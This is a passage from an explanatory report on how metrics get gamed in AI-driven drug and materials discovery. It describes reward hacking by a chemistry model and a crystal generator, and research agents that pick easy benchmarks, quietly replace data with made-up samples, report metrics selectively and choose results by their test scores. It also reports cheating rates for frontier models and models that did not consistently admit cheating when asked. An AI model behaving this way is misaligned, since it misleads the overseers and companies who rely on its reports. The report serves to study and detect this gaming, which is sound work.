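That is a good objection, and it makes the case look more like regressional Goodhart, where a high score partly reflects luck, than like active exploitation. Langevin and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out exploitation by the generators, and they note that many designs were unstable or impossible to make. The cause affects what a company should do next, because better data would help a weak predictor, while a generator that exploits errors also needs limits on where it can search.

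### A chemistry model that found loopholes

Exploitation is easier to recognise when the answers are chemically absurd. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a language model that the research organisation FutureHouse trained on 640,730 chemistry problems. For most problems, the reward was 1 if the answer passed an automatic check and 0 if it didn't. Some checks were exact, such as counting atoms, while others used predictive models, including one that estimated a molecule's solubility in water.

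The developers also needed to check that each molecule the model proposed was plausible. They tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and QED, but the model found ways around them. When a problem required a set number of oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, which contain two linked oxygens and are often unstable. When a problem required higher solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogens and are often toxic. Both answers met the stated requirement, but a chemist would have rejected them.

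Andrew White, one of the developers, described further rounds in an interview with the podcast Latent Space. The model began to include nitrogen gas in its answers because the gas is purchasable, even though it took no part in the reaction. Later the model used acid–base chemistry to move a single atom. White eventually built what he called "a ridiculous catalog of purchasable compounds" to close the loophole.

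To judge plausibility, the developers eventually compared each answer with molecules that people had already made. Their software splits a proposed molecule into its rings and small neighbourhoods of atoms, and accepts it only if every piece occurs in a known compound. Narayanan and colleagues call this check essential. It is also conservative, because it rejects even sensible rings if they are new to the data. Undesirable groups of atoms still appeared in some tasks, so the developers filtered those answers out of a later round of training data and added a bonus for molecule quality near the end of training.

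### A crystal generator that exploited an exemption

The most detailed record of repeated exploitation of computed scores comes from materials science. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a generator to propose new crystals. A proposal counted as a success if it was unique, novel and at least nearly stable. To judge stability, a program compares a crystal's energy with that of known materials made of the same elements. A crystal with much higher energy tends to turn into those materials. The comparison is reliable only if scientists already know most of the competing materials.

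The first reward had no upper limit for stability, and the generator converged on a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds for which the energy model predicted impossibly low energies. After the researchers capped the reward, the generator shifted towards combinations of elements with few known competing compounds, where almost anything looks stable.

The researchers next tried abstention, giving no score to any crystal with fewer than 12 relevant competitors. The training method compares each proposal with others in the same group, making the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Crystals without a score were never penalized this way, and their share of proposals rose from 19% to 58%. Almost all of the increase came from crystals made of a single element, such as ordinary magnesium with its atoms packed in a different pattern. Single-element crystals made up 53.5% of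 the run's successful set, and the community's standard benchmark accepted them as new materials.

The researchers then gave every single-element crystal the lowest reward, and such crystals fell to 0.4% of the successful set. Closing this loophole did not lower the overall success rate, which was 45.5%, compared with 37.6% in the run that exploited it and 13.4% before reinforcement learning. A slower physics calculation, not used in the reward, confirmed 63 of the 67 claims of near-stability they checked. Those 67 came from well-studied combinations of elements, but 23.5% of the final model's successes came from other combinations. For these, the calculation gave similar energies but could not confirm stability because the competing materials were still missing.

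These numbers don't transfer directly to a drug programme. But any molecule generator that learns by comparing its proposals with one another, and skips those its predictor can't evaluate, could likewise avoid poor scores by proposing molecules that the predictor can't evaluate.

### Withholding reward where a predictor is unreliable

Abstention can still work if the generator gains nothing from it. Yoshizawa and co-workers took this approach in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025), designing possible cancer drugs with separate predictors for several properties. Each predictor had a reliable range, defined by how closely a new molecule resembled the predictor's training data. A molecule outside even one range got a reward of zero, the lowest possible, while a molecule inside all of them got a score combining its predicted properties.

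With several predictors, strict ranges may not overlap, so no molecule can satisfy them all. Loose ranges admit molecules for which the predictions are wrong. The system therefore adjusted the ranges automatically to seek both high predictions and high reliability. It produced an already approved drug among its molecules, which is some reassurance that its output is chemically sensible but also shows how close to known compounds such a search can stay.

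A predictor can be inaccurate even for molecules that resemble its training data. The predictors that Langevin and colleagues examined gave conflicting predictions for molecules from the same data sets they had been trained on, so a rule based on resemblance would have accepted those molecules. Someone who doesn't gain from a high score should set the ranges and track the share of proposals that fall outside them during training. In the crystal experiment, a steady rise in that share was the first sign of trouble.

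### Held-out predictors and leaked benchmarks

The control predictors in the 2019 experiment are an easy held-out check. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the generator when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues object that training the controls takes a large part of the data away from the main predictor, which matters when data are scarce. One of the three data sets had just 40 active molecules, so each half had about 20. The control is also a weak check if it makes the same errors as the main predictor, which may well happen when both are trained on data from the same laboratory.

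A held-out check stops being held out once developers repeatedly use it to choose between generators. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to validate the winning solutions on held-out data after the experiment, which limits this problem. In a company, the people who run the generator should not control the held-out data or be able to query it freely.

Even a separate test set can contain examples that closely match the training data. Many programs that predict binding strength learn from PDBbind, a database of proteins with bound molecules, and are often tested on a related benchmark, CASF. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025), Graber and co-workers found that almost half of the CASF examples had a very close match in the training data. When they removed the matches and retrained leading models, performance on the benchmark dropped substantially.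 Much of the earlier accuracy had come from examples the models had, in effect, already seen. Remembering those examples helps little with newly designed molecules, so a benchmark with this overlap overstates a predictor's value most when a generator uses that predictor to score new designs.

Language models make leakage harder to rule out, because their training text probably includes the public chemistry data sets. In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 5,111 questions to avoid this. They grouped molecules by similarity and took the test molecules from groups absent from their released training pool. They also asked only questions that software can answer exactly from a molecule's structure, such as how many rings it has, so scoring needs no predictor that a model could exploit. These questions are less relevant to drug discovery, however, because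 a model can count rings perfectly without being able to predict which molecules make good drugs.

### Laboratory tests and blind challenges

A laboratory assay is much harder to game than a docking program, but it can also give misleading results. Some molecules clump together or stick to many proteins, and others interfere with the assay's light signal. A useful test therefore includes a second assay that works on a different physical principle. The laboratory should be independent of whoever designed the molecules and should report on every molecule submitted, including those it couldn't make or dissolve. Otherwise, a developer can raise a hit rate by leaving out failures.

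Blind challenges add an outside organiser, who sets the problem and keeps the answers secret until everyone has submitted predictions. They follow the example of CASP, which since 1994 has asked teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's success there in 2020 convinced biologists quickly, largely because its developers could not have trained it on the answers.

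CACHE does the same for the search for binding molecules. Its organisers buy and test the compounds that teams propose. The first challenge, with results published in 2024, targeted a part of LRRK2 with no known binders. LRRK2 is a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. The 23 teams proposed 1,955 compounds, and 73 (3.7%) bound in the first assay. After the teams proposed variants of these hits, only seven chemical families showed binding in two different assays. The best compound bound at 18 micromolar, roughly a thousand times more weakly than a typical drug. Three of the seven successful teams used generative design, but methods accelerated by machine learning did about as well overall as exhaustive docking.

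The target was unusually hard, so 3.7% isn't a fair estimate of what these methods generally achieve. Comparing it with the 27% hit rate in Anthropic's protein-design campaign is still useful, even though the two figures concern different kinds of molecule, because CACHE entrants could not raise their score by choosing easier targets.

A more recent challenge, held in 2025, covered properties beyond binding. The benchmarking platform Polaris, the open-science project OpenADMET and the antiviral consortium ASAP Discovery released part of the data from a coronavirus drug programme and kept the rest hidden. More than 65 teams predicted how strongly the hidden molecules inhibited two viral proteins, how they fit into those proteins, and how they would behave in the body, for instance how quickly liver preparations would break them down. One participating team found that older statistical methods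 remained competitive for predicting inhibition strength, while deep learning did clearly better at predicting behaviour in the body. A developer could reasonably use that result to decide which predictors to weight more heavily in a reward.

Challenges of this kind are slow and cover only a few targets. A predictor that does well on chemists' molecules may also fail on molecules that a generator has optimised against it. CACHE comes closer to testing for this failure, because the entrants choose the compounds. A company can run a small version by writing down the target, the assays and the threshold for success, then having an outside laboratory test a fixed number of designs from each training run. Published results can enter the next model's training data, so every round needs new molecules.

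## Results that research agents report about their own work

Some metrics count an agent's findings, such as papers written, hypotheses confirmed, drug targets proposed, or gains on a benchmark (a standard test with published scores). These metrics are easier to game than a laboratory hit rate because the agent often produces both the finding and the evidence for it.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, 10% of which are true. Its experiments detect 80% of real effects and give false positives for 5% of false hypotheses, so it confirms 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones. A less selective agent runs the same kind of experiments on 10,000 hypotheses, 1% of which are true, and confirms 80 true hypotheses and 495 false ones. The second agent is more than four times as productive if productivity is measured by the number of confirmed hypotheses (575 versus 125), even though both agents confirmed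 the same number of true ones.

Paper counts can mislead too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that the spread of AI narrowed the range of topics under study by almost 5%. Productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner, which could explain the difference in output. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data.

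### Four failures in two research agents

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failures. Both agents can turn a machine-learning question into a finished paper without human help. The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in either agent's training data: predicting whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

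The first mistake was choosing easy benchmarks. The researchers made 20 data sets at five levels of difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled the list and asked each agent to pick four. When they also listed the best known accuracy on each data set, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest level. Without those figures, the share was 18%, about what chance would give. Agent Laboratory picked the first four data sets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. An agent that develops a toxicity predictor could make the same mistake by testing it on drug families where existing predictors already do well. High accuracy on those families would reveal little about the predictor's accuracy on new kinds of molecules.

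Data leakage is the use of test data during training. To detect it, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so that without leakage no program could score much above 80% or 70% on that data. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test answers in any of its 20 runs. But in four runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made similar swaps in two runs, and its papers did not mention either swap. In drug discovery, an agent told to test a predictor on 10,000 compounds might use only 300 to save time and report the result as if it had used them all. If the test set also contained close relatives of the training molecules, as in the PDBbind case, they would inflate the score further.

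To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one came out lower. An agent could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one. Neither agent did this consistently, but their choices were arbitrary. When the prompt listed the measures in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, even when it was the lower one. With the order reversed, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others.

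An agent can mislead a drug company even if it chooses arbitrarily which outcome to report. For example, lung function and the number of attacks are both sensible outcomes for an asthma drug. If the agent reports only the one its prompt names first, readers may never learn that the drug failed on the other.

The last failure was selecting results after the fact. Machine-learning researchers normally train a program on one part of the data, choose between versions using a second part, and use the third, the test set, only once at the end. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score is partly luck. Luo and colleagues took five versions of each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on all three parts of the data. They reversed the test scores, left the other scores unchanged, and asked each agent's scoring component to choose again. A component that ignored the test scores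 would have made the same choices. There were 200 choices in each condition.

| Agent | Test scores | Chose the version with the best training results | Chose the version with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

A human scientist might also distrust a program that did well in training and badly on the test. But anyone who acts on that distrust needs fresh data to measure the final version, and neither agent set any aside.

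An agent can easily commit the same failure with patient data. Suppose it tests whether any of 40 biomarkers, such as proteins in the blood, predicts which patients respond to a drug. It counts a result as a finding if p is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong less than one time in 20. If none of the biomarkers is predictive, two will pass on average, and if the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If two pass and the agent reports only those, they will look like discoveries. The simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.00125, but readers can apply it only if they know there were 40 tests.

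### How far this carries to newer models

Both agents are old by the standards of late 2026. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model several generations behind the current ones. Newer models may well no longer pick the first items on a list. Selection after the fact is more likely to persist, because it depends on whether an agent's developers give its scoring component access to the test results.

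*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) describes scoring a whole search by its single best result as standard practice. This is reasonable for one of the paper's tasks, packing circles into a square, because anyone can check the best answer exactly, but much less so for noisy laboratory measurements.

Evidence on current models mostly concerns cheating on computer tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched publicly in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The worst model therefore cheated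 almost 80 times as often as the best, and the two Google models had very different cheating rates.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The definition doesn't include selective reporting, so a low cheating rate is only indirect evidence that an agent will write an honest paper.

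Cheating rates also depend on the task. On cybersecurity tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, four leading models each cheated in 9% to 14% of their 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI attributes much of the variation between models to training techniques. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and found that strict warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. A drug company can use such figures to rule out the worst models, but it would have to measure the cheating rate on its own tasks.

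An honest agent can still have poor research judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let an agent grade its own findings. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee work that meets Epoch's standard. In an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, scoring 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

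There is also evidence that selecting agents on a score doesn't necessarily make them cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite a research agent's code 99 times over eight days. The system kept only the seven rewrites that raised the agent's grade on data the agent couldn't see.

The researchers then tried the agents on a different task, writing small programs that speed up AI training. They showed each agent how fast its program ran in isolation, then checked whether the program also sped up a real training run. The original agent gamed the isolated measurement in 55% of 38 cases, an intermediate version in 39% and the final version in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had built over two years also gamed it in 39%.

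The improvement is encouraging but slight. It amounts to nine cases out of 38 in a single line of agents, and the researchers can't tell which rewrites produced it. One rewrite added a reminder that a hidden test would decide the score, which may have helped. The result also fits the evidence from Luo and colleagues, whose two agents could see their test scores while choosing what to pursue. Srikanth and colleagues hid the grade, but their final agent still gamed almost a third of the cases.

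### Replication by an independent laboratory

Replication is the most direct check on a finding, because a lucky result usually fails the second time. If another laboratory retested every confirmed hypothesis from the earlier example to the same standard, about 66 of the careful agent's 125 (53%) would pass again, compared with 89 of the careless agent's 575 (15%).

The careless agent still has more replicated findings, so a company that rewards this number also has to penalize findings that fail to replicate. If it rewards only the percentage that replicate, an agent can get close to 100% by testing things that everybody already knows.

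Repeating all 575 experiments would be expensive, but a sample is enough to tell the two agents apart. If 30 findings were picked at random from each agent, about 16 of the careful agent's and about five of the careless agent's would pass. The laboratory should pick the sample itself, after the agent has submitted its full list. Even a sample becomes expensive later in drug development, because repeating a clinical finding means running another trial.

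A second laboratory will reproduce any error built into the method, such as a compound interfering with an assay's light signal. Replication misses anything the agent left off its list, and with these experiments it wrongly rejects one real effect in five. It also can't show that a finding matters to patients.

Asking a second AI model to check the first is cheaper, but both may miss the same errors. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers converged. This is a reason for caution, but the study didn't test the models' ability to check data, so it doesn't show that they would miss the same errors there.

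### Analysis plans registered in advance

In a registered plan, researchers state the question, the data, the outcome measure and the statistical test before they see any results. Companies already do much of this for clinical trials. For the biomarker search, a plan would list all 40 candidates and the stricter threshold, so nobody could present the two chance hits as the only ones tested.

An agent could run all 40 analyses in a minute and then register the one with the best result, so the outcome data have to stay locked until the plan is dated. This is easy for a new experiment but nearly impossible for public data, which the agent can download and its model may have seen in training. An agent could also register 40 separate plans with one biomarker in each and later mention only the successful ones. Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry for all hypotheses that AI systems generate,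 which would expose this tactic if everyone used the registry. There are no data yet on how well it would work.

Filing a plan takes little effort, but the stricter threshold makes real effects much harder to detect. A study that would detect a biomarker's real effect 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 would detect it only about 34% of the time at 0.00125, and would need roughly twice as many patients to get back to 80%. If the agent registered its two best candidates instead of all 40, the study would have about a 71% chance of detecting an effect of that size in each, but the agent might leave out the biomarker that works.

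Plans can also get in the way of good science, because some discoveries come from noticing something unexpected. An agent should be able to depart from its plan as long as it records the change and labels the result as exploratory. Claude and the researchers changed their measures halfway through the BigHat project, and such a record would let an outsider see whether the new measures happened to favour the molecules they already had.

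An agent can register an easy benchmark or a nearly meaningless outcome and follow its plan exactly, so registration doesn't show that the plan was good. Registration also doesn't reveal data that the agent made up.

### Review of complete logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI reviewer could find the four failures, using sets of projects in which half had the flaw in question. With only the finished paper, the reviewer was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selection after the fact, the share of flawed projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

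Across the four failures, the reviewer with full access caught 78% of flawed projects but also flagged 30% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would flag 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so a person would have to examine 348 projects to find the 78 flawed ones. The reviewer was a Gemini 2.5 model, and newer models would probably do better. But the researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and natural ones may be harder to spot.

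Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A drug company could do something similar by adding 40 fake biomarkers to its data, made by shuffling real values between patients. An agent that corrects properly for the number of tests should report almost none of them. This check takes little work, but it catches only the kinds of gaming that someone anticipated.

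How thoroughly the logs are checked also makes a large difference to how much cheating is found. Kouremetis notes that an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. When Kouremetis checked 1,518 logs one by one, 37.1% of the passes without a warning involved cheating. The models and set-ups differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a low figure from a quick audit is weak evidence that cheating is rare.

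Asking the agent what it did can't replace reading the log. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The log also has to come from the computer system that runs the agent, because a log that the agent writes or can edit may omit the 38 failed biomarkers, just as the paper does. Even a complete log covers only what happened on that system, so it won't show that a technician discarded a contaminated plate or that somebody ran the analysis elsewhere first.

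Companies that run agents in teams have a further reason to control who reads the logs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Reviewers therefore need the complete log, including rejected work, but the other agents on the team should not have access to it.

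## Candidate counts, development speed and early trial success

Investors can't wait ten years to find out whether an AI drug company is any good, so they judge it by earlier milestones. The usual measures are the number of candidates it has nominated, the months and dollars it took to get from a target to a candidate, the number of its drugs in trials, and the share that get through Phase 1. A company has to reach these milestones to produce a medicine, but there are easier ways to improve each number than finding better drugs.

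### Candidates nominated

A company nominates a candidate when its managers decide that a molecule is ready for the safety studies that precede human trials. No regulator checks that decision. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that Insilico Medicine, one of the most active AI drug companies, had nominated 22 candidates by mid-2025 and 30 by April 2026. Regulators had cleared 13 of its programmes for human trials. Some of the rest are probably too new to have reached that stage, so 13 out of 30 isn't a success rate, but counting only the programmes that regulators have cleared cuts the total by more than half.

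A company can raise its candidate count most easily by relaxing the entry criteria and nominating a molecule with a known, unsolved problem. The problem may surface in animal tests a year later, long after the company has announced its total.

Another way is to work on familiar targets, for which chemists already have protein structures, assays and known binders. Shaywitz relays an analysis by Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug company insitro, which found that about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in the 2024 industry pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs directed against it. AI companies have shown a similar preference. Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues found in *AI in small-molecule drug discovery* that over 60% of these companies' disclosed targets were enzymes such as kinases, a class that chemists know well. A young company may have good reasons to prove its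 methods on a familiar target, but one more drug against a target that already has 50 will probably add little to patients' health.

### Months and dollars

Insilico's chief executive says that the company typically takes 13 months to reach a candidate, and once took nine, compared with about four and a half years by traditional methods. Much of that reduction may well be real, but the company chooses the start date and, because it nominates the candidate, the end date too. Relaxing the criteria for nomination therefore shortens the reported time as well as raising the candidate count. The average also excludes projects that never produce a candidate, because they have no end date.

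Costs are even harder to pin down. For rentosertib, Insilico's best-known drug, the developers' paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, gives roughly 18 months from discovering the target to nominating the candidate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts the cost of that work at about $150,000 but cautions that the figure is industry-reported. Santoro (2026) gives $2.6 million for an Insilico project of the same length. IntuitionLabs cites a company claim that the preclinical programme cost about a tenth of a conventional one. Insilico put the conventional cost at over $400 million, which implies around $40 million for its own programme. The highest figure is more than 250 times the lowest. The figures presumably cover different amounts of work, and a company can quote whichever is most flattering.

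Fast development is also worth little if the drug fails. DSP-1181, designed by the British company Exscientia for obsessive-compulsive disorder, took under a year of exploratory research. In January 2020 it became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Its Japanese developer abandoned it two years later, after Phase 1.

A better measure would divide the time spent on all projects by the number of drugs that reach human trials. If a company runs five projects for 12 months each and one drug reaches a trial, the result is 60 project-months per drug, whereas counting only the successful project would give 12. Managers could no longer improve the figure by leaving out failed projects, though they could still do so by choosing easy targets.

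### Drugs in trials and the "AI-discovered" label

By December 2025, 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials, according to a 2026 conference abstract cited by IntuitionLabs. Another tracker put the number in development at more than 173 by early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. But a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) found 67 still in trials in 2023. Growth to 173 is therefore about sevenfold from the tracker's starting figure, or 2.6-fold from BCG's.

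The counts differ largely because there is no agreed definition of "AI-discovered". AI may propose the target, design the molecule, choose the disease, or merely speed up one step of an ordinary project. Roland (2026) explains in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that, in the programmes the data company IQVIA examined, AI was most often used to design a molecule for a known target. A smaller share used AI to find the target. There is also no threshold for how much AI is enough. Even the company that discovered zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug close to approval, rejects the "first AI-approved drug" label for it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

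A loose label lets companies claim successes and disown failures. After DSP-1181 failed, Exscientia's chief executive said the company had only designed the molecule and its partner had made the clinical decisions. That may be fair, but the division of labour would have been the same if the drug had worked.

The easiest way for a company to get a drug into trials is to start with a molecule that somebody else made, either by buying one or by using AI to find a new use for an old drug. Repurposed drugs made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020 and about 15% of it by 2023. Repurposing can be very good for patients, but an old drug often comes with human safety data, so its progress is weak evidence of a company's ability to design molecules. Mergers also raise a company's candidate count. When Recursion, an American AI drug company, bought Exscientia in 2024, it gained Exscientia's drugs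 without having discovered them.

### The 2024 estimate of trial success

The most widely quoted success rates for AI-discovered drugs come from the same BCG analysis, by Jayatunga and co-workers. They followed the pipelines of companies founded around AI and found 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015. The intervals below are calculated from the counts up to December 2023 in *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*.

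| | Completed | Successful | Success rate | 95% interval | Historical rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 69% to 96% | 40% to 65% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% | 30% to 40% |

The Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, show the range of underlying success rates that fit the counts reasonably well. BCG rounded its Phase 1 estimate to 80–90%.

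In Phase 1, the whole interval lies above the historical range, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. That conclusion depends on the comparison used, because about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1 according to the FDA's public guide, and the interval just includes that figure.

The Phase 2 result comes from only ten drugs, which is too few to support the usual claim that AI-discovered drugs do no better than others at this stage. Their true success rate could be anywhere from half the historical average to nearly double it.

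Both calculations assume that the counts are complete. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that much of the data came from company disclosures, and companies have more reason to announce a success than a failure. If companies had quietly dropped three more drugs in Phase 1, the rate would be 21 of 27, or 78%, with an interval from 59% to 89%, which would overlap with the historical range. Leaving failures out of the denominator is therefore an easy way to raise a success rate, at least while the numbers are this small.

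In this analysis, a drug succeeded if it got through the phase. Companies often stopped drugs because their priorities had changed, and those drugs counted as failures. This could make AI look worse than it is, especially in Phase 2, where companies stopped several drugs for operational or commercial reasons.

### Why Phase 1 success says little about efficacy

Most Phase 1 volunteers are healthy, so their results can't show whether a drug treats a disease, and a placebo would easily pass. A company can raise its Phase 1 success rate by choosing targets that other drugs have already shown to be safe, designing molecules similar to proven ones, or testing only low doses.

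Critics suspect that this explains part of the BCG result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes address established biology, with chemistry less likely to cause safety problems. If so, a fair comparison would be with conventional drugs of the same kind, which probably also do better than average in Phase 1. Those conventional drugs may do better in Phase 2 as well, so an average Phase 2 result could be disappointing for AI.

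IQVIA's newer comparison deals with some of this. It compared AI programmes at small and emerging drug companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the most recent three-year period, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2, they did about as well as the others. Roland argues that if AI were only helping weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them would fail in Phase 2. This argument is sensible, but Roland gives no counts, describes the group as relatively small, and doesn't mention matching by disease or target.

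Phase 1 success still has some value because fewer volunteers get hurt, and protecting them is part of the goal. The software company Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in August 2025 after its Phase 1 trial caused two deaths. A higher Phase 1 pass rate also produces more medicines if pass rates in later phases hold. At BCG's rates, 35 of 100 drugs would get through Phases 1 and 2, compared with about 22 at the average rates from Sertkaya and colleagues. BCG estimated that the chance of passing all three phases would roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%, but it assumed average results in Phase 3, which no AI-discovered drug had completed at the time.

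### Rentosertib

Rentosertib meets even a strict definition of "AI-discovered" because Insilico's software proposed both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within two to four years of diagnosis.

Its Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 centres in China, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial. Doctors randomly assigned the patients to four groups of about 18, which received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial is designed to measure, was safety. Lung function was a secondary endpoint, measured as forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

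Patients who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the placebo group lost 20.3 mL. According to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*, the other two schedules brought no meaningful improvement, even though one of them, 30 mg twice a day, gave the same daily total. A single large dose may work better because it reaches a higher peak in the blood, but picking the best of three small groups also favors chance results. Only 67% of the high-dose group finished treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients stopped because of liver problems.

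The result is promising, and it justified a larger trial. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase 3 patient in September. Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and use the yearly decline in lung capacity as its primary endpoint. This trial will be much harder to pass by luck. Under a metric that counts drugs entering Phase 3, rentosertib would already be a full success, three years before the trial's result is expected.

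### Failures at Recursion and Verge Genomics

Recursion's drug REC-994 was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. In September 2024, Recursion (2024) announced that a 12-month Phase 2 trial had met its primary endpoint, which was safety and tolerability. Brain scans showed smaller lesions in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo, but BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy* reported that neither patients nor doctors noticed an improvement.

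Recursion then kept treating patients, and the early trends faded. It ended the programme in May 2025, according to its statement in Alliance to Cure's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025). Global Genes reports that patients who switched from placebo to the high dose did no better than untreated patients normally do. Recursion dropped two other clinical programmes at the same time. A tally of trials that met their primary endpoint would still include REC-994 as a Phase 2 success.

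The failure at the American company Verge Genomics could be left out of the statistics in a different way. Verge used AI to find VRG50635, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. The company's *Positive Phase 1 safety and tolerability data for VRG50635* reported no serious adverse events in 80 healthy volunteers, so the drug counts as a Phase 1 success.

In *Top Line Results of the Phase 1b, Open-label, Multiple Ascending Dose*, Cadavid, Scannevin and colleagues (2026) report on 50 people with ALS who took the drug. In the patients who gave spinal fluid samples, the drug exceeded the concentration needed to block 90% of its target's activity. But blocking the target apparently didn't help patients, who got worse at about the same rate as before treatment. A third stopped early. Blood levels of neurofilament, a protein released by damaged nerves, also rose, although Cadavid and colleagues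 think the drug may have made nerve cells secrete more of it.

Verge dropped the drug, its only one in trials, after it failed a preplanned efficacy analysis. The official trial registry lists the reason as "lack of risk-benefit data", according to Fierce Biotech's *Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate*. Because the company called the ALS study Phase 1b, a tracker could record one Phase 1 success for the drug and no Phase 2 failure.

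### Phase 2 efficacy against matched projects

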